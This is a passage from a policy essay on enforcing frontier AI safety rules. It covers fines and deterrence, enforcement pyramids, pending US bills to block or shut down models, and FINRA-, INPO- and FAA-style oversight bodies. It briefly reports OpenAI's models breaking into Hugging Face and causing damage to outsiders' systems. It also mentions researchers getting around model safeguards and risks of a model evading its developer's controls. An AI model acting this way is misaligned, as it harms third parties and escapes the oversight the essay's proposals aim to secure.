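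When detection is rare, even fines based on turnover fail to deter. If the authority catches one breach in a hundred, deterring our developer would take a fine of more than $20 billion, or two thirds of its annual turnover. The fine needed to make up for rare detection may be more than the company can pay, a problem the American law professor John Coffee called the deterrence trap in 1981. One way to avoid it is to detect more breaches, so that a smaller fine is enough to deter.

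The calculation also treats a company as one person. The manager who approves the early launch may collect a bonus this year and leave before the company is fined. A fine comes after the breach and can't undo a release, so an authority also needs a way to stop a model that might help someone kill thousands of people.

### The enforcement pyramid

Stopping a product is also a very expensive penalty. A developer with an annual turnover of $30 billion takes in about $82 million a day. If an authority withdrew a model that brings in half of that for 18 days, the developer would lose about $740 million in sales, although it would save some computing costs and some customers would wait. SB 53 contains no power to withdraw a model, but if it did, adding that loss to its $1 million fine would make the break-even chance of detection for the early release 27%, close to the figure for the maximum European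 fine.

Ayres and Braithwaite put stopping the business at the top of their enforcement pyramid. Persuasion forms the wide base, where most cases should end. The steps above it are warning letters, civil fines, criminal penalties, suspension of the company's licence and, finally, permanent loss of the licence. The regulator moves up a step when a company refuses to cooperate and back down when the company cooperates.

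The bottom steps depend on the top ones. Suppose an official asks a developer to repeat a badly designed biological test, and repeating it would cost $20 million. If the official can fine the company at most $1 million, the company saves $19 million by refusing. But if it sees a 5% chance that refusal will lead to the $740 million withdrawal, refusing has an expected cost of $37 million, so it repeats the test. The official may never have to mention withdrawal. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that regulators with the most severe penalties available could speak the most softly. This fits Short and Toffel's finding that close surveillance without explicit threats worked best.

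The power to stop a model deters a company only if the company believes the authority would use it. Withdrawing a widely used model also hurts the hospitals, software firms and government offices that depend on it, so nobody would expect an official to do it over a late report. If the authority can only send a letter or shut the model down, the company can safely ignore the letter in most cases.

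Regulators in other industries have taken intermediate steps. After a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration limited how many of these aircraft Boeing could build each month until its quality controls improved, rather than closing the factory. An AI regulator could similarly bar a developer from accepting new customers for a model, or limit the computing power it uses for research with that model.

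The EU's AI Act comes fairly close to a full enforcement pyramid, with informal talks at the bottom, fines in the middle and withdrawal of the model at the top. If a developer offers during the talks to fix a serious risk, the Commission can make that voluntary commitment legally binding.

The American federal government has the base of the pyramid, where it asks developers to cooperate, and something like the tip, where it stops a model, but little in between. In June 2026 it used export controls to stop Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licences for both models after researchers had found ways around their safeguards. This was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to a model's weights. Developers no longer doubt that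 the government is willing to stop a model, but the threat is less effective because they don't know what conduct would lead it to do so again.

Working up an enforcement pyramid also takes time. Letters and hearings suit a factory whose smoke is slightly over the limit, but a model that can hack into power stations may do its damage within days. Braithwaite's rule that a regulator should start at the bottom is only a presumption, which the regulator can set aside in an emergency. Even the strongest sanction comes too late to stop a model once the developer has published the model's weights.

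### Punishing only those who promised

Some risks are worth taking, so an authority that punishes every risk may do harm. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines an alternative in which developers choose whether to promise to be safe, and only those that break their promise face a penalty. It uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when players copy whoever is doing well.

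In the main example, 100 developers race against one another in pairs, and each race lasts about 100 rounds. In each round a developer either takes safety precautions, at a cost of 1, or skips them and moves 1.5 times as fast. The two share a market income of 4 per round, and whoever finishes first wins a prize of 10,000, which they split if they finish together. Skipping precautions creates a risk r of a disaster, in which the developer that skipped them loses everything it has earned.

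The prize is so large that the other sums barely matter. Two developers each get half of it if both are careful or both are careless. If both are careless, they get it 1.5 times as quickly, but each keeps its half with probability 1 − r. As a pair, they therefore do better by being careless if 1.5(1 − r) > 1, meaning r is below 33%.

Each developer also has an incentive to be careless, because a careless developer that races a careful one takes the whole prize. Suppose a developer faces one careful opponent and one careless one, and half a prize counts as 0.5. A careful developer earns 0.5 against the careful opponent and nothing against the careless one. A careless developer earns 1.5(1 − r) against the careful opponent and half as much against the careless one, for a total of 2.25(1 − r). Being careful is the better strategy only if r is above about 78%.

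Between 33% and 78%, developers would all be better off if they were careful, but carelessness spreads, so they need some outside help. In the model, careless racing is good for everyone below this range, and developers are careful without encouragement above it.

Han and colleagues modelled a penalty as a loss of speed. When an institution penalised every careless developer, it also suppressed careless racing at low risk, where such racing was beneficial in the model. They also modelled a system in which two developers could agree before the race to be careful, and the institution slowed down only those that signed and then broke the agreement. Developers that refused to sign could race as they liked. These agreements made carelessness less common when the risk was intermediate and still let developers race freely when it was low.

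Letting developers refuse to sign would make them safer because those willing to sign are careful only when their opponent signs too. A developer that refuses therefore loses the chance to race against a careful opponent, which was the main reason to be careless. Weak penalties undermine this arrangement. In a version where developers punished each other, inefficient punishment allowed some to sign and cheat.

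The model's results support commitments backed by penalties, but not commitments without them, such as those in the White House accord. The model's stronger penalty cuts a cheating developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a careful opponent. A government would have to suspend a developer's training for long periods to slow it that much, and a $1 million fine would be far too small.

The model also leaves out the probability of detection. In it, the institution knows at once who has cheated and penalises them, whereas real developers that sign up and then cheat may go unnoticed for months.

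A more serious omission is that the model leaves out harm to the public. In a disaster, the careless developer loses its own earnings, and the calculation of what is best for everyone includes only the racers. Suppose that each disaster also causes outsiders losses worth nine times the prize. Careless racing is then worthwhile for society only if r is below about 3%, instead of 33%. The case for leaving non-signers alone depends on carelessness being beneficial in many races, so it is much weaker when an AI system could kill people who never entered the race. The model fits a race to build a better translation tool much better than a race to build an AI that can design pathogens.

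### Enforcement so far

SB 53 faced its first public test in February 2026, about five weeks after it took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework, and therefore the law, by releasing a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as having reached the framework's High level for cyberattacks. The watchdog argued that at that level the framework required safeguards against the model itself, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

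OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model had both High hacking ability and the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests suggested that this model lacked the second ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no fine over the release has become public.

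The case shows how a vague rule makes a small penalty even weaker. To win, the state would have to persuade a court that its reading of OpenAI's document was better than OpenAI's own, and it would probably recover no more than $1 million per violation. An attorney general with many other cases might reasonably decide that this one wasn't worth the lawyers' time.

The break-in at Hugging Face drew a stronger response. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and then sued it in November. The suit is too recent for a judgment. Any claim based on SB 53's reporting duty would be harder to win because Cal OES considers the incident below the reporting threshold. Claims about what OpenAI told the public, or about damage to other people's computers, would not depend on that threshold. Even if the state wins, OpenAI's competitors will have spent years not knowing what the law requires of them.

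The AI Office appears not to have fined anyone since its power to impose fines began on 2 August 2026. Four months is a short time for a European investigation. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. A frontier developer may release several generations of models in two years. The Office can use the threat of a fine to get documents much sooner, and outsiders would not necessarily hear about it.

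The American export controls of June took frontier models off the market, but not as a penalty for breaking a safety rule. Several members of Congress now want to give the power to stop a model a proper legal basis.

### Three bills that would let the government block a model

During 2026, Congress moved towards giving the government the power to stop AI models. In July, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) announced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026). Such an order depends on the technical requirement, because it is useless if the company has no reliable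 way to carry it out. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were discussing a draft in September that would let the federal government block unsafe models and impose a duty of care on AI companies. That draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by early December, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that arranges tests of advanced models and can block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

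The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July. Its original duties included independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments that varied with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act, by Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, is still a discussion draft, but Maloy makes it the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

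| Proposal | Who tests the models | How the government could stop one |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | The regulator can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary can block a release and order emergency halts; models must meet government standards |

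These powers differ in practice when the evidence is unclear. Suppose testers spend a month on a new model and still can't tell whether it would help a novice make a biological weapon. Under MONITOR, the developer has to wait because it doesn't have the permission it needs. Under FRONTIER, the government can block the model only after deciding that it is dangerous, so the developer can probably go ahead. Testers of frontier models often get unclear results, so the choice between these powers may matter more than the size of any fine.

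MONITOR is therefore a licensing law and goes beyond monitored self-regulation. FRONTIER stays closest to monitored self-regulation, since companies could keep setting most of their own standards. But if a regulator can block "dangerous" models without a binding standard for danger, it will have to make one up in each case, and the developer will learn what it is only when it receives the order.

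The SAFE AI Act reaches further inside the company than either of the others. Its evaluators would test models before internal deployment as well as before release. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, a provision that would have been very relevant to Hugging Face. This liability would strengthen deterrence by making a breach cost the company more, without anyone having to prove that it broke a rule.

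The draft includes milder steps too. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises civil penalties for violations and due process for the companies, and reserves the emergency power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". This is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite recommended, and what the federal government lacked in June.

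The main weakness is the timetable. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If frontier models continue to improve at the rate the UK AI Security Institute measured, the cyber tasks they can complete will be about twelve times as long by then. Until the rest of the law took effect, the government could order a halt but would have very few milder measures, much as it does today.

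### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Anthropic has made two considerably different proposals. The first was a confidential draft bill that Politico published in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above SB 53's casualty and damage thresholds. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws.

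"Imminent" is a strict standard. A model that teaches a novice to make a pathogen over the following year is extremely dangerous, but a company's lawyer could argue that no attack is imminent on the day of the release. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it already was to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic replied that the bill contained proposals it had openly advocated since June.

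The second proposal came from Anthropic's chief executive in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and so act before a dangerous model exists. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he would require developers to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

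This is much stricter about blocking models than the October draft, and in some respects it resembles the SAFE AI Act. But it is a set of principles, which a court can't apply until someone defines the terms. The October draft shows how much difference a single word in those definitions can make.

Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. An established developer can pay for evaluators and lawyers and wait for months, but the same expense and delay may put a small competitor out of business. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the plan's reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

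Anthropic's own interests are involved, since a leading company can gain from rules that make it harder for others to catch up. After an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Still, the objection is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. A law could spare small developers the cost of inspections and paperwork by covering only the largest ones, as SB 53's heavier duties do. The waiting period would probably set back the company with the strongest model most, because it has the most to gain from using that model to build the next one. Sacks's charge is more convincing against the October draft, which would have limited the government's power to block models and replaced some of the state laws that now bind Anthropic.

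Suspicion of Anthropic's motives also doesn't settle whether the government should have the power to stop a model. Sacks sees the company's self-interest as a reason to reject its plan for regulation, while Karpf, who is just as suspicious, sees it as a reason not to let the industry regulate itself. If Karpf is right, Congress should adopt Amodei's proposal to let the government block a model, but have public officials decide what counts as dangerous.

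## Industry bodies supervised by a public authority

Under a supervised industry body, companies join an organisation that writes rules for its members, inspects them and punishes breaches. A public regulator approves the rules and can overrule the organisation, so public officials can keep the power to decide what counts as dangerous while leaving much of the daily policing to the industry. The inspectors know the business and can earn industry salaries, but they may be lenient with the companies that pay them. American stockbrokers have worked under such a body since the 1930s, and several AI developers want to copy parts of it.

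### How FINRA works

Nearly every American firm that trades securities for customers must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) describes how FINRA works and proposes a similar body for AI. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA. The SEC requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry.

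To make a major rule change, FINRA sends a draft to the SEC, which asks the public for comments and often takes a few months to decide. Minor changes take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

Suppose FINRA's examiners find that nobody at a brokerage checks whether its brokers make needless trades to earn commissions. FINRA requires its members to have a system for supervising their staff, and Hadfield (2026) explains in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that FINRA, not the SEC, enforces this rule. A panel, normally a professional hearing officer and two people from the industry, hears the case. It can fine, suspend or expel the firm, and an expelled firm can no longer trade. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC can reduce the penalty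 but can't increase it, although it can bring its own case if the firm also broke securities law.

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, showed how such a body can fail. It oversaw the dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, who quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks, dealers almost never used the odd eighths, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and resold them lost at least $250 to this gap, compared with $125 if the gap had been one eighth. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the association had known about the practice and had not properly investigated it. The association then had to separate its regulatory work from running the market and bring more outsiders into its governance.

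Two professors had exposed the problem using records of price quotes. Outsiders have no comparable records for AI developers, whose test results and computer logs are mostly private.

FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories, which Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019). About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Around half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found work in the industry within a year. Even a well-funded body with the power to ban people therefore leaves many offenders in business. The study can't show how much worse brokers would behave without FINRA, because FINRA oversees nearly all of them.

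### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear operators feared that another accident anywhere could end their industry, and in December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. Every company that operates a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to it.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) doesn't approve the standards of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), so INPO isn't strictly a supervised industry body. But the NRC licenses and inspects INPO members' plants and can close them. INPO asks for more than the legal minimum, and its members know that the NRC may step in if they ignore it.

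About every two years, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each US nuclear plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes engineers and managers from other companies, who watch crews at work, examine maintenance and question the staff. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the grades and reports confidential so that people at the plant will speak openly, but Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff can read the reports.

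*Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how the grades worked. Once a year, the head of INPO showed the assembled chief executives each company's grades by name. A chief executive near the bottom of the list sat among colleagues who knew that an accident at his plant might ruin their companies too.

Nuclear plant operators also have financial reasons to care about each other's safety. They jointly own an insurer that covers damage to their plants, requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. Federal law makes operators share the cost of harm to the public. If an accident at any American plant costs more than the $500 million that private insurers cover, every operator may have to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors could owe about $1.66 billion for an accident at another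 company's plant.

At Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, this pressure had little effect until the NRC intervened. INPO had criticised the plant for years, and its owner, Philadelphia Electric, had responded poorly. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. Early the next year, INPO told the company's board that its management was still not fixing the problem. This helped remove the chairman and the president soon afterwards, which regulators rarely manage to do.

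### Did the institute make reactors safer?

American reactors improved greatly after the Three Mile Island meltdown in 1979. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% in the early 2000s. No American reactor has had a meltdown since 1979.

It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. All the operators joined at about the same time, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, as they could for the chemical industry's Responsible Care. After the accident, the NRC also tightened its rules on matters such as training, control rooms and emergency plans. Some of the worst plants closed, and operators were gaining experience and had a growing commercial reason to avoid shutdowns. Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and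 Nuclear Safety* (2014) that safety did not deteriorate, and by some measures improved, at plants sold to companies that competed in electricity markets.

Rees thought INPO deserved much of the credit, and his account of how it changed managers' behaviour is persuasive. But an explanation of how a programme could work is weaker evidence than a comparison with plants that lacked it. INPO also missed serious problems. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick. The corrosion had developed over several years, and neither INPO's peer inspectors nor the NRC had caught it.

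### Boeing's 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates directly to manufacturers, with no industry body in between. It has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's own employees certify parts of the design on its behalf, and no competitor reviews their work.

At Boeing, about 1,500 employees had this role, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. Early in the certification of the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91.

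The MAX had bigger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which could push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down again, and let it act on a single sensor's reading. Boeing originally meant MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed, but later extended it to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, which crashed, killing 189 people. The FAA let the MAX keep flying, although it estimated that December that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft.

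Congressional investigators found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS, and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about this test, but none of them told the agency. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had also deceived the FAA officials who set training requirements for airline pilots, by hiding that MCAS now worked at low speeds. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury acquitted him. Boeing had a strong reason to keep training short, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

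The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA still depended on the company for their salaries and promotions. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, put much of the blame on the government, calling the FAA's oversight grossly underfunded and inadequate. They note that government inspectors had repeatedly warned of this before the crashes.

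Congress kept the system but changed it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts for it and give them advisers from its own staff. Manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems, and managers who interfere with delegated work can face fines. The FAA can't delegate the approval of a new safety-critical feature until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the 2020 law reported that Boeing's reorganised system still made it possible to retaliate against employees who act for the FAA.

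The FAA had the legal power to reject the 737 MAX at any point during certification, but it lacked the staff to notice what Boeing left out, so that power did little good. An AI regulator supervising an industry body would have the same weakness if it only read the body's reports and had no staff who could repeat its tests.

### A FINRA for AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI modelled on FINRA. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later a condition of offering a model in the United States. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to slow the industry if necessary, according to Constantin's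 *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported six days later that the Trump administration was considering a similar plan.

The plan then lost its public half. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a draft executive order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, and the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch their own body by early 2027, without government oversight, to be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

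Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI that would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reports, and certify auditors. Its enforcement powers remained undefined (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The body would resemble FINRA, which regulates US brokers, but it would have no public supervisor like the SEC, which oversees FINRA. Membership would be voluntary, and the body has no known power to expel members.

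Thomas's proposal, published in the legal magazine Lawfare in April, keeps these features. Congress would create a new agency and require every developer above certain thresholds, such as computing power, revenue or research spending, to join an industry body. The agency would probably recognise the Frontier Model Forum, an existing association that included every major American developer except xAI. Members' fees would fund the body, so it could offer market salaries and wouldn't depend on Congress for its yearly budget. It would deal only with catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and dangerous autonomous behaviour.

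Thomas gives the example of a model that scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk. The developer would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If the results were inadequate, the developer would have to improve its safeguards or withhold the model. If it released the model anyway, the industry body could suspend the model and fine the developer, and the government agency could go to court if the body did nothing. In extreme cases, the body could ban the developer from operating.

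As at FINRA, small changes, such as a new version of a test, could take effect immediately, while the agency would have months to approve larger ones. This would be much faster than passing a law. A common rule would also remove the disadvantage a developer faces when it is careful and its competitors are not. Anthropic gave that disadvantage as its reason for withdrawing its promise to pause.

The details matter a great deal, and Thomas concedes in a forum post about the article *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* that many are still unspecified. For example, each member would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors. With a dozen members, the board would need at least 13 independent directors to give them the majority they have at FINRA. Safety staff on loan from developers would also help write the audit rules. They would know a lot but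 expect to return to their employers, which puts them in much the same position as the Boeing employees who worked for the FAA.

The constitution may limit how quickly an industry body could act. American courts let private organisations regulate only under the control of a public agency. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An industry body that banned an AI developer would presumably face the same objection, as might a suspension that did the company lasting damage. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) reproduces the summary of a paper by the law professor Kevin Frazier, who sees a serious case for delegation but warns that its advocates may underestimate these barriers. Congress could reduce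 the problem by having officials confirm an emergency suspension within hours, but some of those officials would need to understand the evidence.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, want private regulators to compete. The government would decide what outcomes it wants and license several firms or nonprofits that can show they know how to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators and obey its rules. The regulator could inspect the developer, collect fines or build software to monitor its models. A developer in good standing with its regulator would also be in good standing with the government.

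For example, the government might require that a model not make it easier for a terrorist to build a biological weapon than it already is with other tools. A private regulator would work out how to test for this and what safeguards to demand. Developers could switch to a cheaper or less burdensome regulator, so regulators would have a reason to invent better methods. They couldn't win customers by being lax, because the government would check the outcomes and could suspend or revoke their licences. A regulator that lost its licence would lose all its customers at once. Hadfield argues that this makes regulatory capture no more likely than with a public regulator, and perhaps less likely.

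Judging regulators by their outcomes could work well for self-driving cars, one of the examples in *Regulatory Markets*. Cars have enough accidents for the government to notice if those under one regulator crash twice as often as the rest. Catastrophes caused by AI are too rare for that. Suppose the developers under a good regulator have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those under a bad one have a 2% chance. After five years, the good regulator has a 97.5% chance of a clean record and the bad one has a 90% chance, so the government would learn almost nothing from their records before a catastrophe happened.

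The government would therefore have to test models itself to judge the private regulators. Thomas similarly objects that officials would duplicate the private regulators' work. Hadfield accepts that the government would need technical staff, but thinks it would need fewer or different experts than if it regulated developers directly.

The small number of frontier developers is an even bigger difficulty. If six developers divided their business equally among three private regulators, each regulator would have two customers and could lose half its income by angering one of them. A regulator with 50 customers would lose only 2%. The government might also hesitate to revoke a licence if that left two of the world's leading developers without a regulator. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition would be hard to sustain with only two or three companies, and they don't propose their model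 for every use of AI. It seems better suited to the thousands of businesses that use AI in hiring, banking or medicine.

| Arrangement | Who writes the detailed rules | Who checks the companies | Role of the public authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | FINRA | FINRA's examiners | The SEC approves rules, hears appeals and can bring its own cases |
| INPO | INPO, in addition to the NRC's rules | INPO staff and engineers from other operators | The NRC licenses and inspects plants and can close them |
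| Boeing and the FAA | The FAA | Mostly Boeing employees acting for the FAA | The FAA certifies the aircraft |
| Thomas's proposal | An industry body | The industry body or outside auditors | A new agency approves rules and can overrule the body |
| Regulatory markets | Competing private regulators | The private regulator each developer hires | The government sets outcomes and licenses the regulators |

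### Capture and antitrust law

An industry body can harm the public by being too lenient with its members, or harm competitors by making rules that only its founders can easily follow. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, fears the second. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he accuses the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

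Thomas thinks this risk is modest, because a company that can spend billions of dollars on a frontier model can also afford to comply with the rules. That argument addresses the cost of compliance but not the content of the rules. Suppose the body required every developer to be able to shut down any copy of its model within an hour. Anthropic could comply, but a developer that lets anyone download its model could not, however much it spent. The rule might be justified, but companies that profit from it shouldn't decide whether it is.

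Companies can use a standards body to block a competitor's product. In 1980 an American fire-safety association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Steel pipe makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. A plastic pipe maker sued under antitrust law, and in 1988 the Supreme Court allowed the claim.

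Antitrust law may also stop AI developers from cooperating in useful ways. Competitors generally may not agree to hold back products or shut out a rival, and an agreement to delay dangerous models could look like either. Congress can grant an exemption, as Thomas proposes, but courts want public supervision in return. In 1963 the Supreme Court let a Texas securities dealer sue the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their private wires to him without giving him a hearing. The SEC had no power to review that decision, so the Court saw no reason to exempt the decision from antitrust law. The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have no statute behind it and no public supervisor, so its lawyers have a good reason to keep its powers weak.

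Funding an industry body through members' fees raises the same conflict of interest as letting developers pay their own auditors. To reduce it, the Council on Foreign Relations article proposes using only money from outside the industry to define what "safe" means, while developers pay for shared testing equipment. It also warns that a body with early access to every frontier model would become a major target for spies, a problem FINRA has never had.

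Supporters of free markets are less worried about companies designing the body. City Journal, published by the Manhattan Institute, wants the industry to organise the body and Congress then to give it enforcement powers, because it believes nobody in government could or should work out the rules. But Aram Gavoor, the law professor it relies on, says companies regulate themselves partly to stave off government intervention. A body designed for that purpose might be a poor starting point for a law. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us...*, draws the opposite lesson from finance and would give self-regulatory bodies only a narrow role under public oversight.

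### Would AI developers punish one another?

Nuclear operators put pressure on one another because an accident at one plant threatened them all. In the 1980s they also had little to lose by helping each other with work such as pump maintenance, since most were local monopolies that didn't compete for customers.

AI developers compete for the same customers, so one company can benefit when another gets into trouble. When the government took Anthropic's best models offline for 18 days in June, Anthropic's competitors could keep selling theirs. But developers also share some risks. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, California began reconsidering its reporting rules for every frontier developer, and a much worse incident might lead Congress to restrict the whole industry. Executives who expect that have a reason to restrain a careless competitor, but so far they have had less at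 stake than the nuclear operators did.

Developers who police their competitors could be too harsh or too lenient. A developer on a disciplinary panel might vote to suspend a rival's model to win its customers. In a body with only a dozen members, leniency is perhaps more likely, because a developer that judges a rival may later be judged by it. FINRA's panels are less exposed to this problem, since a broker from one of 3,000 firms will probably never be judged by the firm he is judging. An AI body should therefore leave inspections and penalties to its own staff and to people from outside the industry, and use engineers from competing developers as advisers.

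A smaller membership also has advantages. Thomas points out that a regulator could watch a dozen developers far more closely than the SEC can watch thousands of brokers, among whom a fraudster like Bernie Madoff could hide. The government could also copy the nuclear industry's shared liability. If a catastrophe at any frontier developer cost each of the others $2 billion, a developer that saw a 2% chance of a competitor's release causing one would face an expected loss of $40 million and have good reason to object. But the same rule would give every member a reason to hide smaller accidents, so inspectors would need a way to learn about incidents without relying on the members.

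## Whether the model holds for the most advanced AI

An industry body would leave AI companies to work out most of the safety details themselves, as safety frameworks do now. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) explains when a government should allow this. It recommends starting with broad principles, such as requiring developers to reduce the risks from their models to an acceptable level, and letting each developer decide how to comply. Regulators and independent outsiders would closely watch what the developers did, while the government urgently built up its own expertise. As people learned what works, specific rules would replace many of the principles.

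### The seven assumptions

This advice depends on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that more detailed rules might be better if any of them is wrong.

Two of the assumptions remain true. People understand the risks of frontier AI poorly, and many safety practices are still new. OpenAI was still working out its safeguards for Critical models in August 2026. By then it considered its rulebook outdated, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

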